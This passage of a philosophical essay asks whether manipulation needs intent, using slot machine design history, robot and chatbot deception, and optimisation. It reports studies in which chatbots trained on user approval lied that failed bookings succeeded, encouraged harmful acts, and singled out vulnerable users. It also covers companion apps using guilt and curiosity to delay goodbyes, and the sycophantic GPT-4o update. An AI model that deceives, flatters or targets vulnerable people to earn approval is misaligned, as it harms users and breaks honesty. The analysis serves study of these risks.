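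Near-misses are harder to classify. Designers could have avoided clustering blanks around the jackpot symbol, and they may have done it to keep people playing. But the evidence that near-misses prolong play is poor. If near-misses don't tend to prolong play, only the designers' mistaken belief that they do can explain why they are there. On the repaired account, near-misses would then not manipulate people into playing longer, but the designers could still be guilty of manipulation under Noggle's 1996 definition, which requires only an attempt.

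In the successful cases, however, the explanation involves people. Somebody noticed or guessed that the fanfare worked and decided to keep it in the next model. Someone who holds that manipulation requires an intention can therefore accept that the fanfare is there because of its effect, and say that this is how a manipulative intention looks from the outside. The slot machine shows that one can describe a machine as manipulative without giving it a mind, but it can't show that manipulation occurs where no one had the effect in mind. Showing that would require a feature that some automatic process kept because it worked, without anyone choosing it for that reason.

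### Can a robot deceive by accident?

A parallel dispute concerns deception, which is usually defined as *intentionally* causing someone to have a false belief. Some robot ethicists reject the intention requirement and ask instead what the deceived person has come to believe.

Their main example is Paro, a furry robot seal that gives comfort to older people. Critics of the broader view argue that nobody is deceiving these people, because nobody is trying to convince them that Paro is a real seal. The ethicists reply that someone who comes to believe that Paro has feelings or cares about her has still been misled, even if its makers only wanted to remind people of a pet. They hold that whether such deception is wrong depends on its effects on people, and they accept that some deceptions do good.

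They support the broader definition with examples from nature and nursing. In polluted areas, the black form of the peppered moth came to outnumber the speckled form because predators found it harder to see. Some people with dementia believe an ordinary doll is a real baby, try to feed it and even give up their beds for it.

The second condition of Pepp and colleagues distinguishes the moths from the doll. The moths evolved to be black partly because the colour hides them from predators, which is the kind of explanation the condition requires. The doll looks like a baby so that children can play with it, and its effect on a confused adult had nothing to do with its design. In this respect it is closer to Jane's streak of mud than to the moths. Someone who looks only at the effect on the one deceived will call both cases deception, but someone who adopts an explanatory condition will accept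 the moths and reject the doll, unless a carer hands over the doll in order to create the belief.

Deception without intention is also easier to accept than manipulation without intention, because ordinary English already allows for it. People say that appearances deceive without implying that appearances intend anything, but few would say that the mud manipulated Jane. So even if robots can deceive without intending to, it takes a further argument to show that slot machines can manipulate without intending to.

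The media scholar Simone Natale uses the term *banal* for a less dramatic kind of deception that is part of how a technology ordinarily works. Users take part in it by exploiting "their own capacity to fall into deception". Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026) apply this idea to chatbots in *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*. Earlier research on deceptive design mostly concerned visible tricks in an interface. A chatbot's friendly tone is harder to classify, because the same cues that make it pleasant and easy to use can lead a person to treat it as a companion. They argue that the model's training and the user's projections produce the deception together, which makes it hard to say who is responsible.

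Narwane and colleagues offer this as a position for discussion, not an experimental result. They illustrate it with *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit in which the parents of a teenager who died by suicide allege that ChatGPT became his main companion and discouraged him from seeking other people's help. They suggest that such harms could count as banal because developers design chatbots to be agreeable, helpful and engaging, not evil. Calling the deception banal describes how it might arise without anyone planning it, but doesn't settle what the company knew or should have done.

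The idea stretches the word "deception" in a second way. For the robot ethicists, deception requires a false belief but not an intention to deceive. The three researchers who kept diaries about Replika had no false belief about its intentions, yet they caught themselves looking for them. If that is banal deception, a person can be deceived by something without holding a false belief about it.

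## The reply that the designers supply the intention

Several accounts that deny that a slot machine manipulates anyone still allow that a person could manipulate players through it. Suppose a farmer rigs a shotgun to fire when someone opens his barn door, then goes to bed. If the gun shoots a burglar that night, the farmer has shot him deliberately, although he was asleep and the gun had no intentions. He formed the intention when he set the trap. Defenders of the designer reply think that slot machines work the same way. The manufacturer decided years ago how the machine should affect its players, so the machine is a tool of manipulation and not an example of manipulation without intention.

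### Borrowed purpose

The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses an example that illustrates how a machine can have a purpose without a mind. A "two-bitser" is the part of an American drinks machine that accepts quarters and rejects other objects. If it accepts a metal slug, we say it has made a mistake, but only because the people who built and use it want it to detect quarters. Dennett then imagines moving the device to Panama, where certain quarter-balboa coins have the same weight, size and metal as American quarters. If the owner of a Panamanian drinks machine chooses the device to detect quarter-balboas, accepting an American quarter counts as a mistake, even though nothing inside the device has changed.

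People give the two-bitser its purpose, and the purpose can change when different people use it. Deborah Johnson, who writes on the ethics of computing, has a similar view of computers. She argues that their behaviour meets four of the five traditional conditions for moral agency, but that they fail the remaining one because they have no mental states and so cannot intend to act. She still thinks it would be wrong to treat them like rocks or rivers, because their behaviour carries the intentions of the people who made them. In *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, Johnson and Powers compare computers to agents who act on someone else's behalf.

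Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, applies similar reasoning to more sophisticated machines. He argues that even a machine that chooses its actions is excused from responsibility, because its designers had already determined the beliefs and desires behind its choices. A slot machine doesn't even choose, so whatever purpose it has seems to belong even more clearly to its designers.

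Dennett would reject part of this, because he thinks human purposes are also borrowed, from natural selection, which shaped people without intending anything. If he is right, a purpose doesn't have to begin with an intending agent. The philosopher John Searle disagrees, holding that human minds have a kind of meaning that they didn't get from anything else. This dispute doesn't have to be settled for the designer reply to explain an ordinary slot machine, since people designed it. But the claim that *every* machine's purpose must come from somebody's intention depends on Searle being right.

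### What the manufacturers wanted

A tool can have side effects its maker never wanted, so the reply also needs evidence of what gambling designers were trying to do. Some of the best evidence is in the patent for the virtual reel, the hidden table a computer uses to set how often each symbol comes up.

Telnaes (1984), in *Electronic gaming device utilizing a random number generator*, wrote that players wanted bigger jackpots. But a slot machine with three reels of 20 stops has only 8,000 possible results, so its top prize must come up at least once in 8,000 plays on average. Adding reels or stops would make large jackpots affordable, but players thought bigger machines gave them a worse chance. Telnaes believed this impression might matter more to them than the published odds. He concluded that it was important to make a machine "perceived to present greater chances of payoff than it actually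 has", within the legal limits.

This is unusually direct evidence that a designer wanted players to have a false impression, but not that he wanted to harm them. The patent doesn't discuss near-misses, and Telnaes also gave reasons for his invention unrelated to misleading anyone, such as preventing tampering and letting manufacturers build every model from the same parts.

Other companies discussed the invention's effect on players before Nevada approved it. At a 1983 hearing, a casino company called Elsinore asked the state's Gaming Control Board to allow virtual reels. It was already testing 44 such machines at the Four Queens in Las Vegas. Harrigan quotes the transcript. The president of Bally's distribution company in Nevada objected in a letter that a reel showing four sevens would mislead players if the computer behaved as though there were only one. He also asked the board member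 who read the letter aloud to add that Bally would design such machines itself if the board approved them and "the market demands".

Ray Pike, a lawyer for the manufacturer IGT, worried about jackpot symbols that would appear just above or below the payline far more often than on it. He called them "phantom" symbols and said that using them as an inducement would be false advertising. When someone asked whether IGT would make machines with virtual reels, he replied that if the board allowed these "tantalizing" symbols, they would be "a competitive advantage" and IGT would certainly want to offer them.

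Both men were objecting to a competitor's product, so they had a reason to exaggerate how deceptive it was. That doesn't explain why they added that their own companies would do the same. The board approved the machines unanimously after hearing that Elsinore's version did not show a disproportionate number of jackpot symbols near the payline.

### Nevada's decision on near-misses

In 1989, Nevada had to decide how much deception to allow in slot machines. Universal, a Japanese-owned manufacturer, had programmed its machines to put jackpot symbols on the payline itself in losing combinations more often than a random draw would have. The Nevada Gaming Commission voted 4 to 1 that this went too far, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Misleading Slot Machines Retrofitted, Nevada Says*. Universal had until the end of the year to alter its machines, which made up nearly 10% of the state's 122,000.

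Pike appeared again for IGT and admitted that the company used "subliminal inducements" above and below the payline. He also said its lights, bells and "loud toots" added to the enjoyment. But he insisted that IGT had never interfered with the payline. Universal's lawyer, Frank Schreck, replied that the difference was like that between being two and three months pregnant. He also accused IGT of stirring up hostility to a Japanese competitor.

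The commission's staff had a better argument for treating the machines differently. Ed Allen, who ran the state's gaming laboratory, said a sophisticated player should be able to work out her chances by counting the symbols on the payline over many spins. She can do this on a machine that shows extra jackpot symbols only above and below the line, but not on one of Universal's. Very few players would benefit from this, though. If a symbol lands on the line once in 72 spins, a player would have to watch about 720 spins to see it ten times, and she would then have only a rough estimate for one reel.

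At the same hearings, manufacturers' representatives implied that near-misses off the payline were an unavoidable side effect of virtual reels. If that were true, designers who wanted large jackpots might merely have tolerated them. Harrigan rejects this because clustering is a separate decision, as a board member had recognised in 1983. He also notes that many machines with virtual reels pay jackpots of only 1,000 credits or less, which machines with old-fashioned reels could easily offer.

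Together with Pike's admission, this makes it likely that at least some manufacturers used near-misses to keep people playing. The evidence that near-misses prolong play is poor, but that doesn't change what those manufacturers were trying to do.

The regulators knew about it too. One commissioner, Lewis, said that near-misses of some kind were present in nearly every machine in every Nevada casino, and hoped that nobody would "tinker with that". Nevada then banned Universal's method but not the other. Australia and New Zealand later adopted standards that forbid machines from improperly indicating a near-miss. Nevada's current minimum standards, in the Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 14, Manufacturers, Distributors, etc* (2026), require a machine to display the outcome in an "accurate and non-misleading manner" but don't mention near-misses.

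### Time on device

These documents concern only a few features. Natasha Dow Schüll's interviews in *Addiction by Design* give a broader picture of what the industry wanted. People in the industry call the time a player stays at a machine *time on device*, and they try to increase it. One game designer told Schüll that he wanted to keep players there as long as humanly possible, because that was what made them lose.

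Casinos also learned to track individual players with loyalty cards. When a player puts her card into a machine, the casino can record how much she bets, how fast and for how long. Schüll describes a system that estimated how much a customer could lose before she would leave unhappy, so that an employee could bring her a small gift as she neared that point. The machine's program contains no information about the player's circumstances, but a casino that uses such a system has fairly detailed information about her and acts on it. Nevada's rules now also allow a machine to use an identifier to determine which games it offers a player, but forbid it to change how it works in response to the share of money it has actually kept.

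IGT's director of responsible gaming described the work differently. She told Schüll that the company's designers didn't think about addiction at all. They thought about beating Bally and other competitors, and wanted to make the machines that earned the most. She meant this as a defence, and it is a fairly good one against the charge that the designers wanted to make people addicted, but a poor one against the charge of manipulation, because a person can manipulate others without thinking about what it will do to them.

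### The answer that it is entertainment

The industry says it sells entertainment and that players get what they came for. At the 1983 hearing, Elsinore's president, Bob Maxey, said that some customers like frequent small payouts while others come to Nevada hoping for a very large one, and that virtual reels let a casino offer both. Casino Enterprise Management, a trade magazine, argued in 2007 that nothing is inherently wrong with an attractive and exciting game, but that regulators should make sure entertainment doesn't become deception.

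Much of this is right. A novelist who ends a chapter on a cliffhanger wants to keep her readers up past midnight, and few of them feel wronged. If wanting to hold someone's attention were enough for manipulation, most popular culture would be manipulative. Anyone who gives the designer reply therefore has to explain *how* a machine keeps its players playing.

One test is whether a feature would still attract people who understood it. Readers know what a cliffhanger is and enjoy it anyway. A chime after a real win would probably pass too. A reel that appears to offer better odds than it does seems likely to fail, since Telnaes wanted it to attract players by giving them the wrong impression. Hyte, a member of the board that approved virtual reels, said that no casino would agree to post the odds on its slot machines, because that would take away "the mystery, the excitement and entertainment".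 If he was right, some of the players' enjoyment depended on not knowing the odds.

But ignorance can also be part of an honest game. People who buy a mystery novel don't want the publisher to print the murderer's name on the cover. Likewise, no player wants to know the result of the next spin in advance. But the odds are closer to the price of playing, and people usually want to know a price before they pay it.

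### From aiming at harm to not thinking about it

Suppose a factory empties its waste into a river and people downstream fall ill. Their illness is the same whatever the owner intended or knew. He may have wanted to make them ill. He may have wanted only to get rid of the waste, knowing it would make them ill. He may have suspected that it was dangerous and gone ahead without checking, which is *recklessness*. Or the danger may never have occurred to him, although any sensible owner would have thought of it, which is *carelessness*.

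There is no good evidence that gambling designers belong at the top of this scale. None of them seems to have wanted players to lose their homes, and a ruined customer has no more money to spend. But the industry can't call players' losses an unwanted side effect, since a casino's income from a machine is the money players lose on it. The industry aims at these losses, which are just the price of an evening out for players who can afford them but harm those who can't.

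Companies probably know that this will happen to some of their customers, even if they can't tell which ones. Schüll cites studies that attribute between 30% and 60% of the revenue from gambling machines to problem gamblers. The range is too wide for the estimates to be very precise, but even the lowest is too high for a company that has read them to regard harm as a rare accident. A company that suspected harm wasn't rare and chose not to find out would be reckless. An engineer who programmed a machine to play a tune whenever a line pays, and never wondered how it would affect a player who had lost money on the spin, would at worst be careless.

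The evidence that manufacturers aimed to influence players is much stronger than the evidence that they aimed to harm them. Manufacturers wanted people to keep playing, and some also wanted them to have a false impression of their chances. Those aims are enough for manipulation on several accounts that require an intention. Manufacturers who wanted people to keep playing and didn't care how they achieved it meet Marcia Baron's condition, and the sentence in Telnaes's patent closely fits Robert Noggle's 1996 definition. So someone who holds either view can accept that slot machines have no intentions and still say that people have used them to manipulate players.

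### The chairman who did not care

Foreseeing a harm and intending it are easy to define separately, but people seem to find them harder to tell apart when judging someone who has done damage. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language*, tested this with a story about a company chairman. A vice-president tells him that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and it harms the environment. Other participants read the same story with "help" in place of "harm".

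When the programme did harm, 82% of participants said that the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Knobe reports in a later article that only 23% said he had helped it intentionally when the programme did good. In both stories he knew what would happen to the environment but cared only about profit. A second pair of stories with the same structure gave similar results, and many later studies have found that people judge bad side effects as more intentional than good ones.

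Researchers disagree about why. People's disapproval may distort their judgement of what the chairman had in mind, or the ordinary word "intentionally" may be partly moral. Participants may also be responding to the chairman's contempt for a concern he ought to have taken seriously, since he dismisses a colleague's warning out loud. That would explain why they don't credit him when the result is good, since someone who doesn't care about doing good deserves no praise for it.

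On any of these explanations, the result is a reason for caution about slot machines. Readers who have just learned of Mollie's two-day binges and lost life insurance will probably find it natural to say that the manufacturer ruined her on purpose. They can check that judgement by imagining that the machines had a good side effect instead, such as giving lonely widowers somewhere to meet. If they would not say that the manufacturer intentionally relieved the widowers' loneliness, they should hesitate to say, on the same kind of evidence, that it intentionally ruined Mollie. Knobe grants that ordinary language is not the final authority on what is intentional. The experiments are a reason to be wary of inferring an aim from the damage, but they don't cast doubt on documents in which people stated an aim, such as Telnaes's patent.

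### Three machines with the same code

Suppose three casinos each have a slot machine running identical code. A company wrote the code for the first machine after studying how to keep people playing. An engineer who knew nothing about players copied the code for the second. The third was meant to run a much duller game, but a fault scrambled its memory and happened to produce the same code. Such a fault is extremely unlikely, but it lets us change the intention and keep everything else the same.

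A player who moves among the three machines sees the same near-misses, hears the same fanfares and loses money at the same average rate. Whichever machine she plays, she is just as likely to lose her rent and to say that the machine hates her. The table compares the machines on blame and on two of the definitions of manipulation.

| Machine | Who is to blame for the design? | Manipulation, if it requires an aim | Manipulation, if the feature must be there because of its pull |
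|---|---|---|---|
| Built to hold players | The company that wrote the code | Yes, by the company | Yes |
| Copied in ignorance | The engineer, if he should have checked | Not by the engineer | Probably, if he copied it because it earned well |
| Produced by a fault | Nobody, until someone notices | No | No |

A definition that considers only the effect on the player, such as Anne Barnhill's, has to give the same verdict on all three machines.

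Defenders of the designer reply can say that two things with the same effects may still need different names. A perfect copy of a banknote buys the same groceries as a real one, but its origin makes it a forgery. Whether something counts as manipulation may also depend on its origin. Comparing the three machines doesn't rule this out, but it does show that the designer's intention makes no difference to whether the player sees a mind in the machine, loses track of time or is harmed.

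A victim's harm may not depend on anyone's aims, but people who want to prevent further harm have good reason to find out what those aims are. If a regulator bans the fanfare, the company that set out to hold players will look for something else that works, whereas the casino with the faulty machine may just have it repaired. Nevada's decision had a somewhat similar result. It stopped Universal from putting near-misses on the payline, but competitors went on putting them above and below it.

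A case somewhat like the faulty machine has occurred in practice. Harrigan (2008), in *Slot Machine Structural Characteristics*, found that the method Nevada allowed for producing near-misses above and below the payline also unintentionally produces some on the payline. He explains this as *feature interaction*, in which parts of a program that each work as intended combine to do something nobody planned. The match is only partial, because the designers did intend the other near-misses. But it shows that even when we know why a machine has one feature, we can't assume that someone intended another.

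### Selection by the casino floor

Competition among machines can spread a feature even when nobody understands its effect. A casino has limited space and tends to replace machines that earn little with copies of those that earn more, which its manager can do using only the accounts. Suppose that 10% of the machines have some harmful feature, that each of them earns 20% more than a machine without it, and that every year the casino divides its floor in proportion to what each kind earned. The ratio of machines with the feature to machines without it starts at 1 to 9 and grows by a factor of 1.2 a year, so about half of the machines have the feature after 12 years and about 90% after 24.

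Dennett, in *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"*, quotes a nineteenth-century critic who was appalled by a similar idea in Darwin, that something could make a perfect machine without knowing how to make it. The casino floor is a less pure example of this than natural selection because people take part at every stage. Engineers propose the games, and managers keep the profitable ones. Their intention is the ordinary commercial one of earning more, which a florist also has, and it needn't include any idea that a certain sound makes losses feel like wins.

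The real history was less blind than the example, because Bally and IGT recognised in 1983 that virtual reels could mislead players. Both said that they would make such machines if the rules and the market allowed. Competition seems to have affected them mainly by making their scruples costly to act on. Real selection is also slower and less reliable than in the example, because a game's earnings also depend on where it stands, who plays it and luck. A harmless feature can also spread because it is in a popular game.

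Even so, selection weakens the claim that someone must have intended the harm each harmful feature of a gambling machine causes, or the particular influence that led to it. It also divides the responsibility. The manufacturer has to answer for what it built and what it could have learned about the effects, the casino for what it kept on the floor once it had the records, and the regulator for what it approved after hearing the objections. The designer reply is right that people are responsible for these machines and owe an explanation for them. But those people need not have intended the machines' effects on players, since a game that an indifferent manager kept for its earnings can keep someone playing just as long as a game designed for that purpose.

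## When optimisation selects the harmful feature

People choose the features of a slot machine, even if a casino manager later keeps the machine only for its earnings. Developers of feeds and chatbots instead choose a measure, such as minutes watched or approving clicks, and run a procedure that tries many outputs and makes the ones that score well more common. This is called *optimisation*, and developers often use it because they don't know in advance what will score well.

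A defender of the designer reply can look for the person who wanted a slot machine's fanfare, but there may be nobody who wanted a particular video in a feed to reach a particular viewer. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) uses the term *misspecification* for a gap between the task a designer had in mind and the task she set. Suppose she wants people to enjoy a video service and measures enjoyment by minutes watched. A video that people hate but can't stop watching will then score as well as one they love.

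*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways a system could come to manipulate people without its designers intending it. A language model can pick up manipulative writing from the human text it learns to imitate. Optimisation can also reward manipulation directly. For example, a video recommender might steer people into a very long series because they are reluctant to abandon something they have already spent hours on.

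### Three ways to say goodbye

Suppose a company runs a chat app and wants people to use it for longer. A developer asks a language model for three replies to a user who says goodbye, and puts them into the app without much thought. The app sends each reply to 1,000 users and counts how many write back. After that, it follows a simple rule. For 94 of every 100 farewells, it sends the reply with the best record so far, and for the other six it picks one of the three at random, in case their performance has changed.

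| Reply | Users who write back, out of 1,000 | Share of later farewells |
|---|---|---|
| "Goodbye, and sleep well." | 40 | 2% |
| "See you tomorrow. I'll have a new quiz for you." | 70 | 2% |
| "You're leaving? I'll be all alone here." | 120 | 96% |

With samples this size, chance would rarely produce a gap as large as that between 70 and 120. The app now shows nearly every departing user a message that appeals to guilt, though nobody at the company wrote a policy of inducing guilt. The program stores three texts and a count for each, and would work just as well if the texts were in a language no employee could read.

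Pepp and colleagues hold that a feature manipulates if it tends to bypass people's rational decision-making and is there partly for that reason. On the first day, the third reply is in the app only because a language model happened to produce it. A week later, nearly every user who tries to leave sees it, because it keeps people in the app. On their account, the reply has become manipulative, even though nobody has changed its wording or formed a new intention.

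This verdict depends on why people write back. If they stay because they find the reply funny, the reply may not bypass their judgement. The program's counts can't show the reason, because they record only that people stayed.

### Farewells in real companion apps

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found similar messages in real apps that offer chatbots as friends or partners. For each of six apps, they ran 200 conversations in which a language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. Two people checked the replies to the goodbye for tactics such as complaining that the user was leaving too soon or hinting at something she would miss. They found at least one tactic in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai. They found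 none in replies from Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation.

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a chatbot built for the experiment and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies at random and could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 people only read such an exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

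| Reply to the farewell | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to stop using the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complaint that the user hasn't answered | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Plea that it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

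Of the five tactics, the plea is the closest to the guilt-inducing reply in the example, and it kept people for the shortest time. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, while anger led people to send more messages without staying longer. Many people were also just being polite. In about three quarters of the conversations that continued, the person said again that they were leaving.

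If the company in the example had tested these replies, its program would therefore have selected the hint rather than the plea. The company would probably have kept the hint, because people who read it were no more inclined to abandon the app than those who read a neutral goodbye. Selection by results can favour the tactics users are least likely to resent. But these were single conversations with an unfamiliar chatbot, and guilt may matter more to someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

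The audit can't show how the tactics got into the apps. De Freitas and colleagues take Flourish's clean record as a sign that a company's aims make a difference. But they say nobody yet knows whether the tactics come from optimisation, developers' instructions to the model or side effects of further training. Nor is it known whether the designers know how common the tactics are. The tactics may also come from a model imitating clingy characters from fiction, or from users, since Character.ai advertises millions of user-created characters.

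The message's origin matters on Pepp and colleagues' account. If a developer told the model to make users feel guilty, the designer reply is correct. If an automatic test kept the message because it worked, the case is like the example a week after launch. If the model copied the message from a romance novel and nothing selected it for its effect, the case is like the first day.

Companies can profit from such messages. Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, in *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, quote a user who found that arguments with a chatbot quickly used up the free messages, "and then you have to pay". When a companion writes "Don't abandon me", another user sometimes comforts it and sometimes presses a button to get a different reply, then feels bad about ignoring the first. Hiniker and colleagues suggest how a company could make money from each pattern they describe. This potential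 for profit is a reason to suspect that somebody or something selected the patterns, but a profitable feature can also arise by accident.

Delaying someone's goodbye by a minute is also far less serious than ruining her life. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on people's relationships, and a follow-up four weeks later found the word games more habit-forming than the companion.

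### Training a model on approval

Outsiders can't see how the companion apps acquired their tactics, but Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced similar behaviour through training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with small language models that already behaved safely in most of the situations they tested. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. After every round, training made the kinds of reply that earned approval more likely and the others less likely.

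In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and got an error message that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors. After a few rounds of training, the chatbot told them the booking had gone through, or asked whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. In another setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist to people who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal. These users rewarded encouragement, so it learned to encourage them.

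Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible in this way, while the rest rewarded sensible advice. The chatbot learned to tell the two groups apart, encouraging the susceptible users and advising the others properly.

Nobody had told the chatbot to look for vulnerable people, but doing so can earn more approval. Suppose good advice pleases 98 users in 100 and harmful encouragement pleases the other two. A chatbot that gives everyone good advice gets 98 approvals, and one that identifies the other two and gives them harmful encouragement gets 100. The susceptible users' descriptions of themselves suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the effect persisted when the researchers left this clue out.

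The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour made little difference, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk people out of booking. The trained models often scored no worse than the originals on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

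All the users were simulated, and the researchers had set some of them up to reward bad advice. The experiment therefore shows what training can do if some real people would reward it, not how many would. It isn't excessive to assume that 2% would. Williams and colleagues also cite a study from the same year, in which Wen and colleagues found that training on human evaluators' judgements can lead a model to mislead the evaluators about whether its answers are correct.

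### The update that OpenAI withdrew

A milder case involved real users. In April 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's GPT-4o model in a way that made it much more *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered and agreed with people too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

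The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

This case is difficult for the designer reply because OpenAI had stated the opposite intention in its Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. OpenAI has an interest in presenting the episode as a mistake, and its explanation of the cause was an early assessment. The quick withdrawal is consistent with a mistake, but a company that feared bad publicity might have done the same.

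Perhaps nobody planned the flattery, but people at OpenAI chose to add the new reward and to launch the update. Before the launch, some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, while the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its launch process. It went with the users, and later called this the wrong decision.

### Flattery compared with what?

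In several experiments published in *Science* in 2026, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot were more likely to think they had been in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. An earlier version of the study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), reports that they also trusted the chatbot more, rated its answers more highly and were more likely to say they would use it again. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, which may partly explain the effect.

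These ratings help explain how flattery survives selection. If developers train a model on users' approval, or keep whichever version brings people back, they will tend to get one that leaves people less willing to apologise. This is an inference, because the experiments measured people's ratings and didn't train a model on them.

Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, objects to calling the results evidence of harm from chatbots, because whether using a chatbot harms someone depends on what she would have done otherwise. She might have complained to her husband instead, and he might have taken her side even more readily. The study found that chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, but the humans were advice columnists and strangers on Reddit. In one experiment, the researchers also instructed the non-sycophantic chatbot to regard the user's behaviour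 as unjustified and morally unacceptable.

Tappin illustrates the point with an experiment on loneliness. People who talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes felt less lonely afterwards, as did people who talked to an anonymous stranger online, but people who watched YouTube or sat with their thoughts did not. The chatbot therefore looks helpful compared with YouTube but unremarkable compared with the stranger.

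The objection is correct about whether chatbots leave people worse off overall, because a setback to someone's interests has to be measured against some baseline. But a chatbot could be better for someone than an evening alone and still be worse than it would have been without training on approval. The right test of whether *optimisation* has selected a harmful feature is therefore to compare a chatbot with the feature to the same chatbot without it. The study comes close to this, although a chatbot told to condemn the user is a poor stand-in for an ordinary one that doesn't flatter.

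### Definitions that can do without intent

Researchers who study such systems need a definition of manipulation they can apply to a program. Kenton and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to express an AI system's intent mathematically, and that asking a system what it is trying to do won't help, because its answer may not be trustworthy.

Kenton and colleagues' definition of manipulation leaves out intent, as Carroll and colleagues explain. It requires that the person's response benefit the system, which one can check against the objective the system is optimising. It also covers the influence's effect on the person, such as bypassing her deliberation, giving her a faulty mental state or threatening her with repercussions. The guilt-inducing farewell easily fits this definition. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is broad and might also include harmless cases,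 such as a story that plays on the reader's emotions.

Carroll and colleagues don't settle on one definition. They identify four ingredients that a definition might include, and the farewell program has some of them but not others:

- An *incentive* exists if some behaviour would raise the system's reward during training. The program has an incentive to send the guilt-inducing reply, since its score is the number of people who write back.
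- *Intent* is present if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will affect its objective. The program only compares three counts, so it hardly qualifies.
- *Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. A user can read the reply, but she can't tell that it won a contest against two others.
- *Harm* depends on the user. One person loses a minute, and another loses an hour's sleep every night.

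Incentive resembles the second condition of Pepp and colleagues but is weaker. A system may have an incentive to manipulate and never learn how, whereas Pepp and colleagues require that the influence help to explain why the feature is there. Carroll and colleagues recognise that a system may not act on its incentives, and they use intent to pick out the systems that reliably do. The farewell program reliably acts on its incentive without any planning, which suggests that a system can do so without intent in their sense.

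### Is the optimiser itself an agent?

An optimiser that adapts to its effects on people may have intentions of its own. Henry Ashton, one of Carroll's co-authors, has proposed a test based on criminal law. Under this test, a system intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it.

By this test, the farewell program arguably intends users to stay. It has three replies to choose from and counts who stays after each. It predicts from its records that the third reply will keep the most people, and each person who stays raises its score. But it doesn't intend them to feel guilty, because it can't observe guilt. A host who has learned that a certain remark keeps his guests from leaving, and has never wondered why, would be in much the same position.

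Kenton and colleagues later proposed another definition, that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. The farewell program meets this definition too. If users began to leave when they saw the guilt-inducing reply, the program would soon switch to another one. An ordinary slot machine does not, because it would keep playing its fanfare even if the sound drove players away. A chatbot's status is less clear. After training, it may keep giving the same kind of reply, whatever the effect on people, until somebody retrains it. In that case, the system that adapts is the whole training process, including the staff who run it.

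There is also a good case for answering no, because an intending agent needs to represent the effect it intends, and three counts in a table represent a person being persuaded to stay very poorly. Carroll and colleagues say that when they refer to a system's intent, they are making no claim about whether it has a mind, and that designers remain responsible for its safety.

In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook argues that modern AI systems are neither tools nor full agents. A video recommender trained to maximise watch time pursues its goal effectively across many situations, and its parts work together well. It learns from experience and adapts to each user. But it acts only when someone opens the site, can't reflect on its goals and has no body. Crook calls a system *adversarial* towards a person if it behaves as if maximising a measure that depends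 on her acting against her own considered goals. The system needn't represent those goals or intend to frustrate them.

Crook argues that the mixture is dangerous because people recognise agents by features that recommenders lack, such as bodies and movement, so they aren't wary of them. Crook admits the evidence for this step is only suggestive. Some evidence from gambling points the other way. Seeing a slot machine as humanlike kept the Italian students playing, though it made some of Kim and McGill's participants warier. Labelling a feed as an agent might therefore make some people more careful and others more attached to it.

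If an optimiser has intentions, it could manipulate people without its designers intending it to. But this is consistent with the view that manipulation requires an intention, because the intention would be the machine's. The most sophisticated systems are therefore not the best counterexamples to that view.

When Williams and colleagues had one of their trained models write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning often endorsed deceiving users, supposedly for their own good. That looks like intent, but earlier research has found that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. The farewell program writes no reasoning and has no concept of guilt, so it is a cleaner test of whether harm requires intent.

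### When ignorance ends

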